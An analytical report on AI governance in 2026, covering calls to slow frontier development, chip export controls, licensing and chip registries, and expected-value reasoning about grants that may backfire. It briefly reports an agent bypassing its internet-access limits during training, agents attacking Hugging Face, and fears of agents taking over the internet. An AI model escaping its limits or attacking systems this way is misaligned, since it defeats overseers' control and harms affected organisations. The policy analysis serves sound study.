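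Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or attack computer systems to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had concluded that the industry must slow down, as he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment research.

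Belrose's point about research quality and Amodei's change of position both assume that researchers learn most from models similar to the dangerous ones. This assumption counted against a pause in 2023 and favours slowing down in 2026, provided that today's models are similar enough, which they may not be. If the models of 2029 differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, two years of work on today's models could teach researchers much less than Amodei hopes.

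#### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed. The signatories warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

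The statement's many signatories asked for the ability to slow down but disagreed about using it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination* quotes from their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wanted everyone to coordinate and slow down.

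OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. First, AI systems were now helping to build their successors, and he thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, he had concluded from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that a group of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

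His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI.

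Others opposed a slowdown, including President Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, so he objected more to coordinated slowing than to caution. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

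#### What the pauses reveal about a backfire

OpenAI stopped some work in 2026 without a law or an agreement requiring it to. It paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses were responses to specific failures, so they show that a leading company can stop when it has a strong reason, but not that companies would stop for months as a precaution.

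Anthropic's delay in November comes closer to testing that. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

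Competitors did not visibly wait. Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This is weak evidence that development shifts elsewhere, because Google had probably planned the releases long before and might have made them anyway. Better evidence would be customers, researchers or investors leaving Anthropic for a faster rival. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors, at least, did not leave at once. A six-week delay is also too short to show what a year's delay would do.

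The risk of driving development into secrecy is easier to see. After Amodei's September essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. If companies keep developing models but stop releasing them, outsiders will know less about the best models, and the danger inside the companies will keep growing. Todd warns that American companies could begin a rapid acceleration in secret, since they don't have to tell the government what their models can do. Embedded evaluators would help, but Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not fully delivered the access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

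Amodei's newer proposal is meant to avoid both secrecy and a sudden jump. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that would slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for research on its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. The wait would apply to each generation of models, so progress would be slower throughout, and developers would have less unused capacity to release at once than after a long halt.

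Others think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who says that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause in advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Their bill would allow more time than Amodei's plan, but it would also give foreign developers longer to catch up if they did not join in.

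The most important question in this dispute is probably whether they would catch up. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, yet he wants an extra year or two for safety work. If Chinese progress continued at the same rate, the United States could not take that much extra time on its own and stay ahead. Even six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. Amodei's plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or some other way of holding China back.

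The calculation is less discouraging if Chinese developers are partly following American ones. A company can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, which is called distillation, and copy methods that others have shown to work. Such a follower slows down when the leader does. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the question is whether China would advance the frontier itself. Nobody has seen Chinese developers lead for long enough to know whether they would. They publish strong research of their own, so it would be unwise to assume they would stop where the Americans did.

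An agreement would avoid much of this problem. Todd expects China to have a stronger incentive than the United States to agree to a slowdown, because China is behind and worried about the risks. The response in the Global Times gives little support for this, though a government may reject a rival executive's plan in public and still bargain in private. After a summit in September, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. An agreement to limit training would go much further, and each side would need a way to verify it.

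Commercial interest also affects how much weight Amodei's judgement deserves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leader gains from rules that keep every company in its current position. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to delay its own next model while competitors continued. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is more sceptical. He says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

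On the present evidence, a slowdown of a few months would probably help if it included all the leading American companies, came when AI was taking over AI research, and opened the companies' internal work to inspection. The extra time would be useful, and the companies' lead is long enough to allow it. A halt of a year or more in the United States alone could easily do harm. If China verifiably took part, the main argument against a long slowdown would disappear, although Belrose's worry about a sudden jump at the end would remain.

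### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. AI developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run frontier models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports such restrictions to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. His proposals to slow AI down therefore depend partly on whether the restrictions work.

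Supporters expect fewer chips to slow Chinese progress and so lengthen the American lead. The leading companies could then use some of this lead to work on safety. Marsh calls this plan "burn the lead". The government would help build a lead of at least a year, then use it for automated alignment research.

The controls could also leave the world worse off. Chinese buyers who can't import chips legally have a reason to smuggle them, which makes it harder to track the chips and verify any later agreement. Chinese companies also have a reason to build their own chip industry. Once that industry can meet China's needs, the United States can no longer restrict the supply or offer chips in exchange for China accepting limits. Some people would remove the controls for this reason, to keep China dependent on American chips.

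Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are fairly consistent. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, which fits Amodei's 6 to 12 months. Supporters of the restrictions can argue that China has many excellent researchers and plenty of money, so a shortage of chips must explain much of the delay. Opponents can reply that three years of restrictions have produced a lead of only several months, too short for the long safety effort that was supposed to justify them.

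DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose efficient models surprised the industry in January 2025, has become evidence for both sides too. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, cite it as an example of restrictions encouraging workarounds, because Chinese firms responded by building models that need less computing power. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. These can both be true, since the shortage may have slowed DeepSeek at first but also led its engineers to learn methods that will help them for years.

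Smuggling is a real problem, but nobody has a good estimate of its scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That would buy several thousand chips, which is enough to be useful to one developer but far fewer than the largest American data centres hold. Investigators don't know how many other networks they have missed, so the case gives only a minimum for the total.

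Chinese chip-making was still limited in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia sells millions. He was defending his own policy, and the figure will have changed since. How fast Chinese production grows matters more than the size of the gap in any one year. If China needs another decade to make enough good chips, the controls will have mattered through the period when many people expect transformative AI. If it needs only three years, the controls may mainly have helped create a competitor outside American control.

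The controls would be hard to judge even with perfect figures, because they also affect the chance of an agreement. Marsh argues that if the United States wants an agreement and China is reluctant, better American prospects in a race give China a reason to negotiate. But if both are fairly willing, he argues, making the race safer for the United States reduces what it would give up for a deal, and the two sides may no longer find terms they both accept. He concludes that there is significant "sign-uncertainty", meaning that the same policy could help or hurt. Opinions also differ within the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he worked with.

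The reactions to Amodei's essay suggest that neither government was eager in September 2026. Trump wanted to win, and the Chinese press treated the proposal as a trick, so neither half of Marsh's argument clearly applies. The two governments agreed on the incident channel despite the controls, which counts against the claim that restrictions make all cooperation impossible. But the channel did not require either side to give up any capability, so it is weak evidence of whether they could agree to limit training.

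Controls on chipmaking equipment look more promising than controls on the chips. A ban on chip sales gives Chinese factories more customers, whereas a ban on equipment makes those factories harder to build. Muehlhauser thought in 2023 that equipment controls also help keep the world's advanced chips in a single supply chain, where governments could later add safety measures. Marsh mostly agrees, but warns that a ban may speed up China's equipment industry enough to outweigh the delay in the long term. He would relax the limits on chips whose location can be verified, to give Chinese buyers a reason to accept monitoring rather than smuggle.

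The expected date of transformative AI matters as much for chip controls as it does for subsidies. If it is expected within about three years, there is good reason to favour the controls, because China can't replace the missing chips by then. The industry that the controls encourage is a much greater concern if transformative AI is expected in fifteen years. The case for equipment controls is reasonably good across a wider range of dates, but the evidence on chip controls alone doesn't justify confidence either way.

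### Licensing frontier models and tracking chips

A government can't enforce or verify a slowdown unless it knows who is training large models. Muehlhauser proposed in 2023 that developers should need a licence to build a frontier model and another to assemble a large cluster of advanced chips. He also wanted the government to track the chips, because a developer could otherwise evade every other rule by using undeclared ones.

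The expected benefit is that officials would see a dangerous training run coming and could demand better security or testing before it went ahead. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that chips are a useful place to intervene because courts can punish a company they can identify and reach, but can do little about a foreign government or an anonymous criminal. Both still need chips, which come from a small number of suppliers.

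A chip registry, a database of advanced chips with their owners and locations, is one of only a few policies Marsh recommends with confidence. The United States could start without anyone's permission. Large data centres take up a lot of space and give off a lot of heat, so intelligence agencies could find most of them abroad, and existing emergency powers would let officials demand records at home. He would also prepare equipment that restricts a data centre to running approved models, so that a future agreement to stop training wouldn't force companies to unplug their machines.

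#### Surveillance and computing underground

Cowen was willing to accept some liberally applied rules because every new iPhone needs regulatory approval and this has hardly held back progress. But he opposed chip security features as surveillance, and wondered whether he would still be allowed to bring in a computer from Mexico. These features could let a government check what a chip is doing, limit its use or shut it down remotely.

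Muehlhauser's proposal would have tracked only chips above a high threshold, such as the one in the 2022 export rules, and ordinary computers don't contain such chips. Cowen's worry is still reasonable, because the threshold might not stay that high. If new methods let people train dangerous models with fewer and weaker chips, officials will have to watch many more people or accept that they can't see everything.

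Much of this argument therefore depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs. The most advanced models now need enormous data centres, which belong to a few companies and governments and are very hard to hide. DeepSeek's efficiency is evidence that any given level of ability needs less computing over time. So a new danger will probably appear first in a few huge data centres and become available to smaller groups later. A registry would help in the interval, when governments could prepare defences, but it could not contain the danger forever.

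Activity might move underground for similar reasons. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that when a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only the established companies may shift business to less scrupulous ones. The market for frontier models is hard to enter because a newcomer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. Strict rules are therefore less likely to drive frontier training underground than to affect developers of small models, who could move abroad or ignore the rules. The smuggling cases show that people will hide chips when enough money is at stake, but a domestic registry that forbids nothing would give them much less reason to do so than an export ban does.

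#### Who would gain power

Licensing could concentrate power in the government, the largest companies or both. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, made this objection to Amodei's plan in November. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would hold the off switch. He also expected the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and shut out competitors. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers would reduce the risk to competition, but it would not limit the officials' power.

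A lack of oversight can also concentrate power. Marsh thinks much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret, and he considers the United States fairly resistant to a seizure of power by its own government. He admits that giving the executive branch more expertise could increase the chance of bad regulation or a takeover of the industry, but he regards this as a minor drawback. He also proposes a joint committee of Congress with the power to summon the heads of AI companies, so that the president's staff would not be the only people in government who understood the technology.

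In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a reason to be careful with licences, though the argument also serves OpenAI's interest in continuing to develop AI. Curl and Rozenshtein explain why competition is not enough by itself. Several developers may catch one another's mistakes, but they also pressure one another to neglect safety, and dozens of companies are harder for an agency to supervise than three.

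Which of these dangers is greater depends on the institutions. There is little direct evidence, because no country has run a strict licensing system for frontier AI for long enough to provide it. Bullock's account of Anthropic's lobbying suggests that American companies want to limit the government's powers at least as much as they want to raise barriers against competitors, so a weak regulator looks more likely in the near future than an overbearing one.

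#### Whether officials could recognise a dangerous model

A weak regulator could still do harm by reassuring people. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model that fails independent safety tests, which is close to requiring a licence. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation will fail, because neither scientists nor officials can reliably predict what a model might do. If it did fail, companies would continue as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

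Zvi supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its actual decisions. The testing failures of 2026 add to the doubt, because Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of how its models would behave. If tests miss the worst models, licensing those models may mainly make politicians less worried about them.

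The security rules that often accompany licensing could also make things worse. Protecting a model against theft by a foreign government would keep it from some dangerous people, but Marsh points out that it could also leave outsiders knowing less about what the company is doing, which would make a secret acceleration more likely. Stronger security may also intensify the race, because companies have more reason to spend money on getting ahead if they don't expect rivals to steal their models. Requiring companies to admit inspectors when they tighten security would deal with most of the secrecy, but not with the stronger incentive to race.

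Tracking and licensing should therefore be judged separately, even though advocates usually propose them together. A registry of the chips in large data centres looks worthwhile because it provides useful information even if nobody can yet recognise a dangerous model, and it intrudes on very few people. A licence that lets officials refuse a training run could prevent much more harm, but its value depends on tests that don't yet work well and on an agency that the largest companies can't capture. Remote shutdown features need the most caution. A government can easily stop keeping a registry, but chips with a built-in off switch will stay in use for years, and a later government or a hacker could use the switch for other purposes.

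## How can a goal that might do harm still be worth pursuing?

A chip registry could do some harm and still be a good idea, if the likely benefit is large enough to make up for it. Expected value is the standard way to weigh the two. With v for the value of each possible outcome and p for its probability,

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A harmful outcome has a negative value, so it lowers the total.

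Muehlhauser did this sum for two imaginary grants of $1 million, in a footnote to his 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's work. One grant has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units

The other also has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect:

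0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units

This riskier grant, called the example grant below, costs $50,000 per unit of benefit, twice as much as the harmless grant's $25,000, but its expected benefit is still positive. A funder who made ten such grants would expect four to succeed, two to do harm and four to do nothing, for a total of 200 units. Ten harmless grants would produce 400 units from the same number of successes.

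The example grant's chance of harm could also double to 40%, or the harm could be twice as large, before the grant stopped doing good on average. Someone who refuses every grant that might do harm would turn it down, and might instead fund a safe one with a 10% chance of producing 100 units, which is worth only 10 units on average. The safe grant could still be the better choice for someone who thinks harm counts for more than an equal benefit, but the risky one is worth more when harm and benefit count equally.

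### Better than nothing, but below the funding bar

A funder with a limited budget also has to consider what else the money could do. The funding bar is the minimum expected benefit per dollar that a funder accepts, and it should roughly match what the next-best grants would achieve. Open Philanthropy traditionally used a "100x bar", but in 2020 it was still working out a threshold for grants aimed at the long-term future. For illustration, suppose the bar is 25 units per $1 million.

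The example grant fails this test because its expected benefit is only 20 units. Funding it anyway would still do some good in expectation, but 5 units less than the money could have done elsewhere. Possible harm means a grant needs a much higher chance of success. A grant that can only succeed or do nothing needs a 25% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it needs a 45% chance of success.

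Several modest changes would bring the example grant up to the bar:

| Change to the example grant | Calculation | Units per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 − 20 | 20 |
| Chance of harm falls from 20% to 15% | 40 − 15 | 25 |
| Chance of benefit rises from 40% to 45% | 45 − 20 | 25 |
| Size of the harm falls from 100 units to 75 | 40 − 15 | 25 |
| Budget falls from $1 million to $800,000 | 20 ÷ 0.8 | 25 |
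| Care halves the chance of harm but costs 5 units | 40 − 10 − 5 | 25 |

Nobody can reliably tell a 20% chance of harm from a 15% chance when the goal is a new AI law, so a funder will often be unsure whether a grant clears the bar. A grant that narrowly misses it does only slightly less good than the money could have done elsewhere. It is much more important to avoid funding work that does more harm than good.

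The bar is a test for spending money and is little help in judging which goals deserve support in general. A senator voting on a licensing bill isn't spending a charity's budget, so it may be enough for the senator that the bill would do more good than harm. A funder can also decline to pay for a campaign and still hope it wins. But showing that a goal would help on balance isn't enough to show that a charity should fund it.

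### What care is worth

In the last row of the table, the funder cuts the chance of harm from 20% to 10%. Harm then subtracts 10 units instead of 20, and the care taken subtracts 5, so the grant gains 5 units overall. The 5-unit loss could come from a delay, or from a weaker version of the policy that more people accept. It could also represent money spent on care. At a bar of 25 units per $1 million, $200,000 would buy 5 units elsewhere, and a $1.2 million grant that produces 30 units just meets the bar.

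Care of this kind reduces only the harm from execution. Suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points of harm come from achieving the goal and only 5 from carelessness. Flawless execution would then raise the grant's value from 20 units to 25, and if it cost 5 units, the funder would gain nothing by paying for it. Most of the harm from the testing failures of 2026 was avoidable, so spending heavily on care in testing makes sense. Care would help a campaign for chip subsidies much less, since most of the possible harm comes from the subsidies themselves.

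When the harm would come from success, learning whether the goal is a good one before committing to it, through research or perhaps a small pilot, is more useful. If the funder could find out in advance whether the example grant would do harm, it could cancel the grant when it would and keep the 40 units expected from the remaining cases. Perfect research would therefore be worth 20 units, as much as the original grant. Research that identified half the harmful cases and raised no false alarms would be worth 10. This is a good argument for Open Philanthropy's early decision to spend much of its AI governance money on finding out which goals would help, provided that research could identify them.

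### Could a few goals do enormous harm?

The example grant's worst outcome is only as bad as its best outcome is good, but this may not be true of real goals. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argued in *Counterproductive Altruism* that a few well-meant projects probably do vastly more harm than the rest.

*Counterproductive Altruism*, by Kokotajlo and Oprea, is about effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that much of the movement's appeal depends on the belief that the best charities and projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. If so, the distribution of good done has a "heavy tail", which means that extreme results are much more common than under a bell curve. They claim that the usual reasons for expecting a heavy tail of good projects are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of bad ones.

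One of Kokotajlo and Oprea's reasons is that a project's effect is often the product of many separate factors, and when many varying numbers are multiplied, a few results are far larger than the rest. For example, a law that covers ten times as many developers and lasts ten times as long could have a hundred times the effect, whether the law is good or bad. Another is that a project can crowd out a better one, and the loss is then as large as the success its founders hoped for. They accept that crowding out a better project may be less likely than success.

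They also argue that before anyone has studied a project, its effect could plausibly lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Given this uncertainty, someone who accepts that the benefits could be enormous has no obvious reason to rule out enormous harm.

A small chance of disaster is enough to spoil the example grant. Move 2% of the probability from "no effect" to a loss of 1,000 units:

0.38 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.02 × (−1,000) = 0

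The grant is still nearly twice as likely to help as to harm, but on average it now achieves nothing. A funder might not learn this from experience for a long time. If the funder made 20 separate grants with this risk, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none ended in disaster, in which case the funder could easily conclude that such grants were worth 20 units each. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude more generally that a whole class of projects can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good.

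#### How strong the argument is

Multiplication explains why some effects are huge but not why some huge effects are bad, because multiplying positive numbers never produces a negative one. For an effect to be bad, at least one factor has to be negative. Few people think a negative factor is likely for malaria nets, but for many AI goals, whether there is one is the main unknown. The argument is therefore stronger for mixed-sign goals than for much ordinary charity.

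A sceptic could reply that people choose projects they expect to help and drop the ones that go badly. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* similarly argues that because people search for effective projects and slowly abandon the others, they will find some outstanding ones even if the underlying distribution has no heavy tail. The same process should remove many harmful projects, but only where people can see the harm, which is rarely easy in AI policy.

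Another reply is that failed projects usually do nothing, because it's hard to change the world, even by accident. This is convincing for a research paper that nobody reads, but less so for a national policy, which will affect many people if it succeeds.

The leading AI companies are probably the most serious example of a possible disaster in this field. People worried about the dangers of AI helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's list of grants made at least partly for AI governance includes one to OpenAI in 2017. If such companies brought dangerous systems years closer, they may have done more harm than all the other grants on the list did good. Their defenders can argue that the same researchers would otherwise have worked for Google or Meta, perhaps with less concern for safety. We can't know what would have happened without these companies, but a well-meant grant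 might do worse than waste money.

The sum should also include the chance of a great success. If the example grant has a 2% chance of producing 1,000 units as well as a 2% chance of destroying 1,000, the two cancel out and the grant is worth 20 again. With a 3% chance of the great success and a 1% chance of the disaster, it is worth 40. If those two chances are swapped, it is worth nothing. The result depends on small differences in probability that nobody can estimate, so a funder should not rely on the sum alone.

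The argument is still useful for deciding which dangers to investigate. Cutting the chance of losing 1,000 units from 2% to 1% is worth 10 units, the same as cutting the chance of losing 100 units from 20% to 10%. A funder considering a campaign for licensing might therefore worry less about irritating a few legislators and more about whether the law could give one agency or company lasting control over AI. Kokotajlo and Oprea add that stopping someone else's disastrous project can be one of the best things a person does.

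### Why the best-looking goal is probably overrated

Funders compare many goals and choose the ones that look best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this makes them too optimistic about the ones they choose, even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose ten intermediate goals are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 10 units of the truth. The highest of the ten estimates will almost certainly be too high, by about 15 units on average.

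*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for different numbers of equally good options. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 56% of the standard deviation with two options, 85% with three, and 154% with ten. So the more goals a funder considers, the more suspicious they should be of the one that looks best. The best-looking of the ten worthless goals would seem at least as good as the example grant about one time in five.

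The curse is more dangerous when goals can do harm. If each of the ten goals would really do 5 units of harm, the highest estimate would still average about 10 units of benefit, so the funder would pay for a harmful goal expecting it to help.

The proof compares the chosen goal, C, with the truly best goal, B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's because the funder chose C, and C's true value is no higher than B's because B is the best. C's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as B's. B's error averages zero, so C's must average zero or more.

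The curse is weaker when the goals really differ in value, because a much better goal usually gets the highest estimate on its merits. Suppose three goals are worth −10, 0 and 10, and the errors are the same size as before. The funder will choose the right goal 73% of the time, but the highest estimate will still be about 5 units too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this figure from about 2 in a correction to their original paper, after finding an error in their simulation.

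Shared errors also reduce the problem. If an analyst exaggerates the danger from AI, every goal that would reduce it will look too good, but the ranking of those goals may not change. However, some AI goals depend on the same question in opposite ways. An analyst who is wrong about whether faster progress is dangerous will overrate either slowing AI progress or subsidising chips, and underrate the other. In the passage that Ben-Haim reproduces, Smith and Winkler expect errors in opposite directions to increase the disappointment.

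#### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before studying that particular goal. In its simplest form, the corrected value is a weighted average:

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Both spreads are standard deviations. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between goals, w is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If the errors are much larger than the real differences, w is close to 0 and the analyst should mostly stick to the prior. The ten worthless goals don't differ in value, so w is 0. With a prior of zero, the winning estimate of 15 shrinks to zero, which is that goal's true value.

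Suppose grants of this kind are worth zero on average. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, w is 0.5 and the example grant's estimate of 20 units is corrected to 10. If the errors are twice as large as the real differences, w is 0.2 and the corrected value is 4.

The funding bar needs the same adjustment, because it depends on the funder's estimates of what its other grants would achieve. If the alternatives are well-studied health charities, the bar will hardly change and the example grant will fall further below it. If they are other AI grants with equally rough estimates, the bar will fall too.

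When all the estimates are equally uncertain and share the same prior, the correction lowers them without changing their order. In that case, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains, people expect too much from what they choose, but they don't choose badly. When some estimates are much more uncertain than others, the choice itself can be wrong.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this with 30 imaginary charities. Half were well studied, and half were speculative, with errors in their estimates four times as large. The two kinds were equally good on average. An evaluator who picked the charity with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Always picking the well-studied charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives. After shrinking the estimates, the evaluator picked a well-studied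 charity 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two kinds 75% of the time.

The result assumes that the true effects of speculative charities don't vary more than those of well-studied ones. If they also varied four times as much, the formula would give both kinds the same weight. If true effects have heavy tails, so that a few goals really are enormously good or bad, an extreme estimate is more believable and should shrink less, but if the errors have heavy tails, it should shrink more. Both may well be true of AI goals.

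Muehlhauser wrote about the optimizer's curse long before he wrote about sign uncertainty. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, he imagined someone showing Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, an analysis that gave work on AI risk an astronomical expected value, and concluded that some scepticism would be justified. Karnofsky later led the funder where Muehlhauser worked on AI grants.

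A reader of that post gave an example of how the correction can change a choice. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of how many. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, of which the highest is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box marked 60 is worse than the one marked 50.

The practical difficulty is finding a prior. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and AI governance has no good source for them. Nobody has a list of past AI policies with their true effects on the risk of catastrophe, so nobody knows how much those effects vary or how large the errors in estimating them usually are. titotal warns that a poor correction could even make the estimates worse. GiveWell, which has much better data, doesn't correct explicitly for the curse and relies mainly on close scrutiny. It also discounts particular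 results that look doubtful, such as the measured benefit of treating children for intestinal worms, which it multiplies by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

A more practical precaution is to ask people who had no part in the choice to estimate the winning goal's value again. Bastani et al. (2026), in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain that analysts overstate a policy's gains when they use the same model to choose and evaluate it, because nothing corrects the errors that led to the choice. A new estimate also has errors, but those errors didn't influence the choice. For the ten worthless goals, an independent estimate of the winner would average zero. Independent estimates are hard to get in a small field, where most available experts have read the same arguments and may share the same mistakes.

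### Comparing a goal with what would otherwise happen

In these sums, zero stands for what would happen without the grant, which could be much worse than the world today. Suppose AI would do 500 units of harm without the grant. The example grant could then leave the world at −400, −500 or −600. It would still make a difference of +100, 0 or −100, so it is still worth 20 units.

This sum already includes the harm of doing nothing, so adding it again would count it twice. However dangerous AI is, only the part of the danger that a goal would remove counts in its favour. The danger alone therefore doesn't support an advocate's claim that almost any action is better than none.

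Doing nothing can have its own risks, which are easy to leave out. Suppose that, without a careful licensing law, there is a 30% chance that legislators will pass a hasty one after an accident, and that the hasty law would do 100 units of harm. Doing nothing is then worth −30 units. Suppose also that the funder had valued the example grant at 20 units by comparing it with a world where no hasty law ever passed. If the grant would halve the chance of a hasty law, the world with the grant is worth 20 − 15 = 5 units. That is 35 units better than doing nothing, so the grant is well above the bar. If the grant would not affect that chance, both worlds lose 30 units and the grant is still worth 20.

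Other people's plans can make a grant less valuable. If there is a 50% chance that another funder would pay for the same project, the example grant's own effect falls to 10 units, though the other funder's money then becomes available for something else. Suppose instead that a more careful team might pursue the same goal at the same cost with half the chance of harm, making its version worth 30 units. If the example grant causes that team to stay away, the world is 10 units worse off, even though the goal is good and the grant is better than doing nothing. If the grant would always keep the team away, it does net harm when the team had more than a two-thirds chance of acting without it.

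Waiting is often another option. Suppose a year of research would halve the chance of harm, but the delay would reduce the possible benefit by a quarter, to 75 units. The grant would then be worth 0.4 × 75 − 0.1 × 100 = 20 units, so waiting would gain nothing. If the delay reduced the benefit by only a tenth, the grant would be worth 26 units and would pass the bar, before subtracting the cost of the research. The case for waiting is weaker the sooner transformative AI arrives, because a year's delay is then likely to lose more of the benefit.

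## What if the probabilities cannot be trusted, or harm counts for more than benefit?

Every sum so far has taken the example grant's 20% chance of harm as known. Suppose instead that the funder asks several specialists, and their answers range from 10% to 50%, each with a sensible argument behind it. If the chance of benefit stays at 40%, the grant could be worth as much as

0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 30 units

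or as little as

0.4 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = −10 units

so the funder can't tell whether it would do more good than harm. Better numbers wouldn't settle everything either. Someone who trusted the 20% might still turn the grant down, because they are afraid of making things worse or because they think harming people is worse than failing to help them. Philosophers have worked on each of these problems, mostly with examples that have nothing to do with AI.

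### Cluelessness

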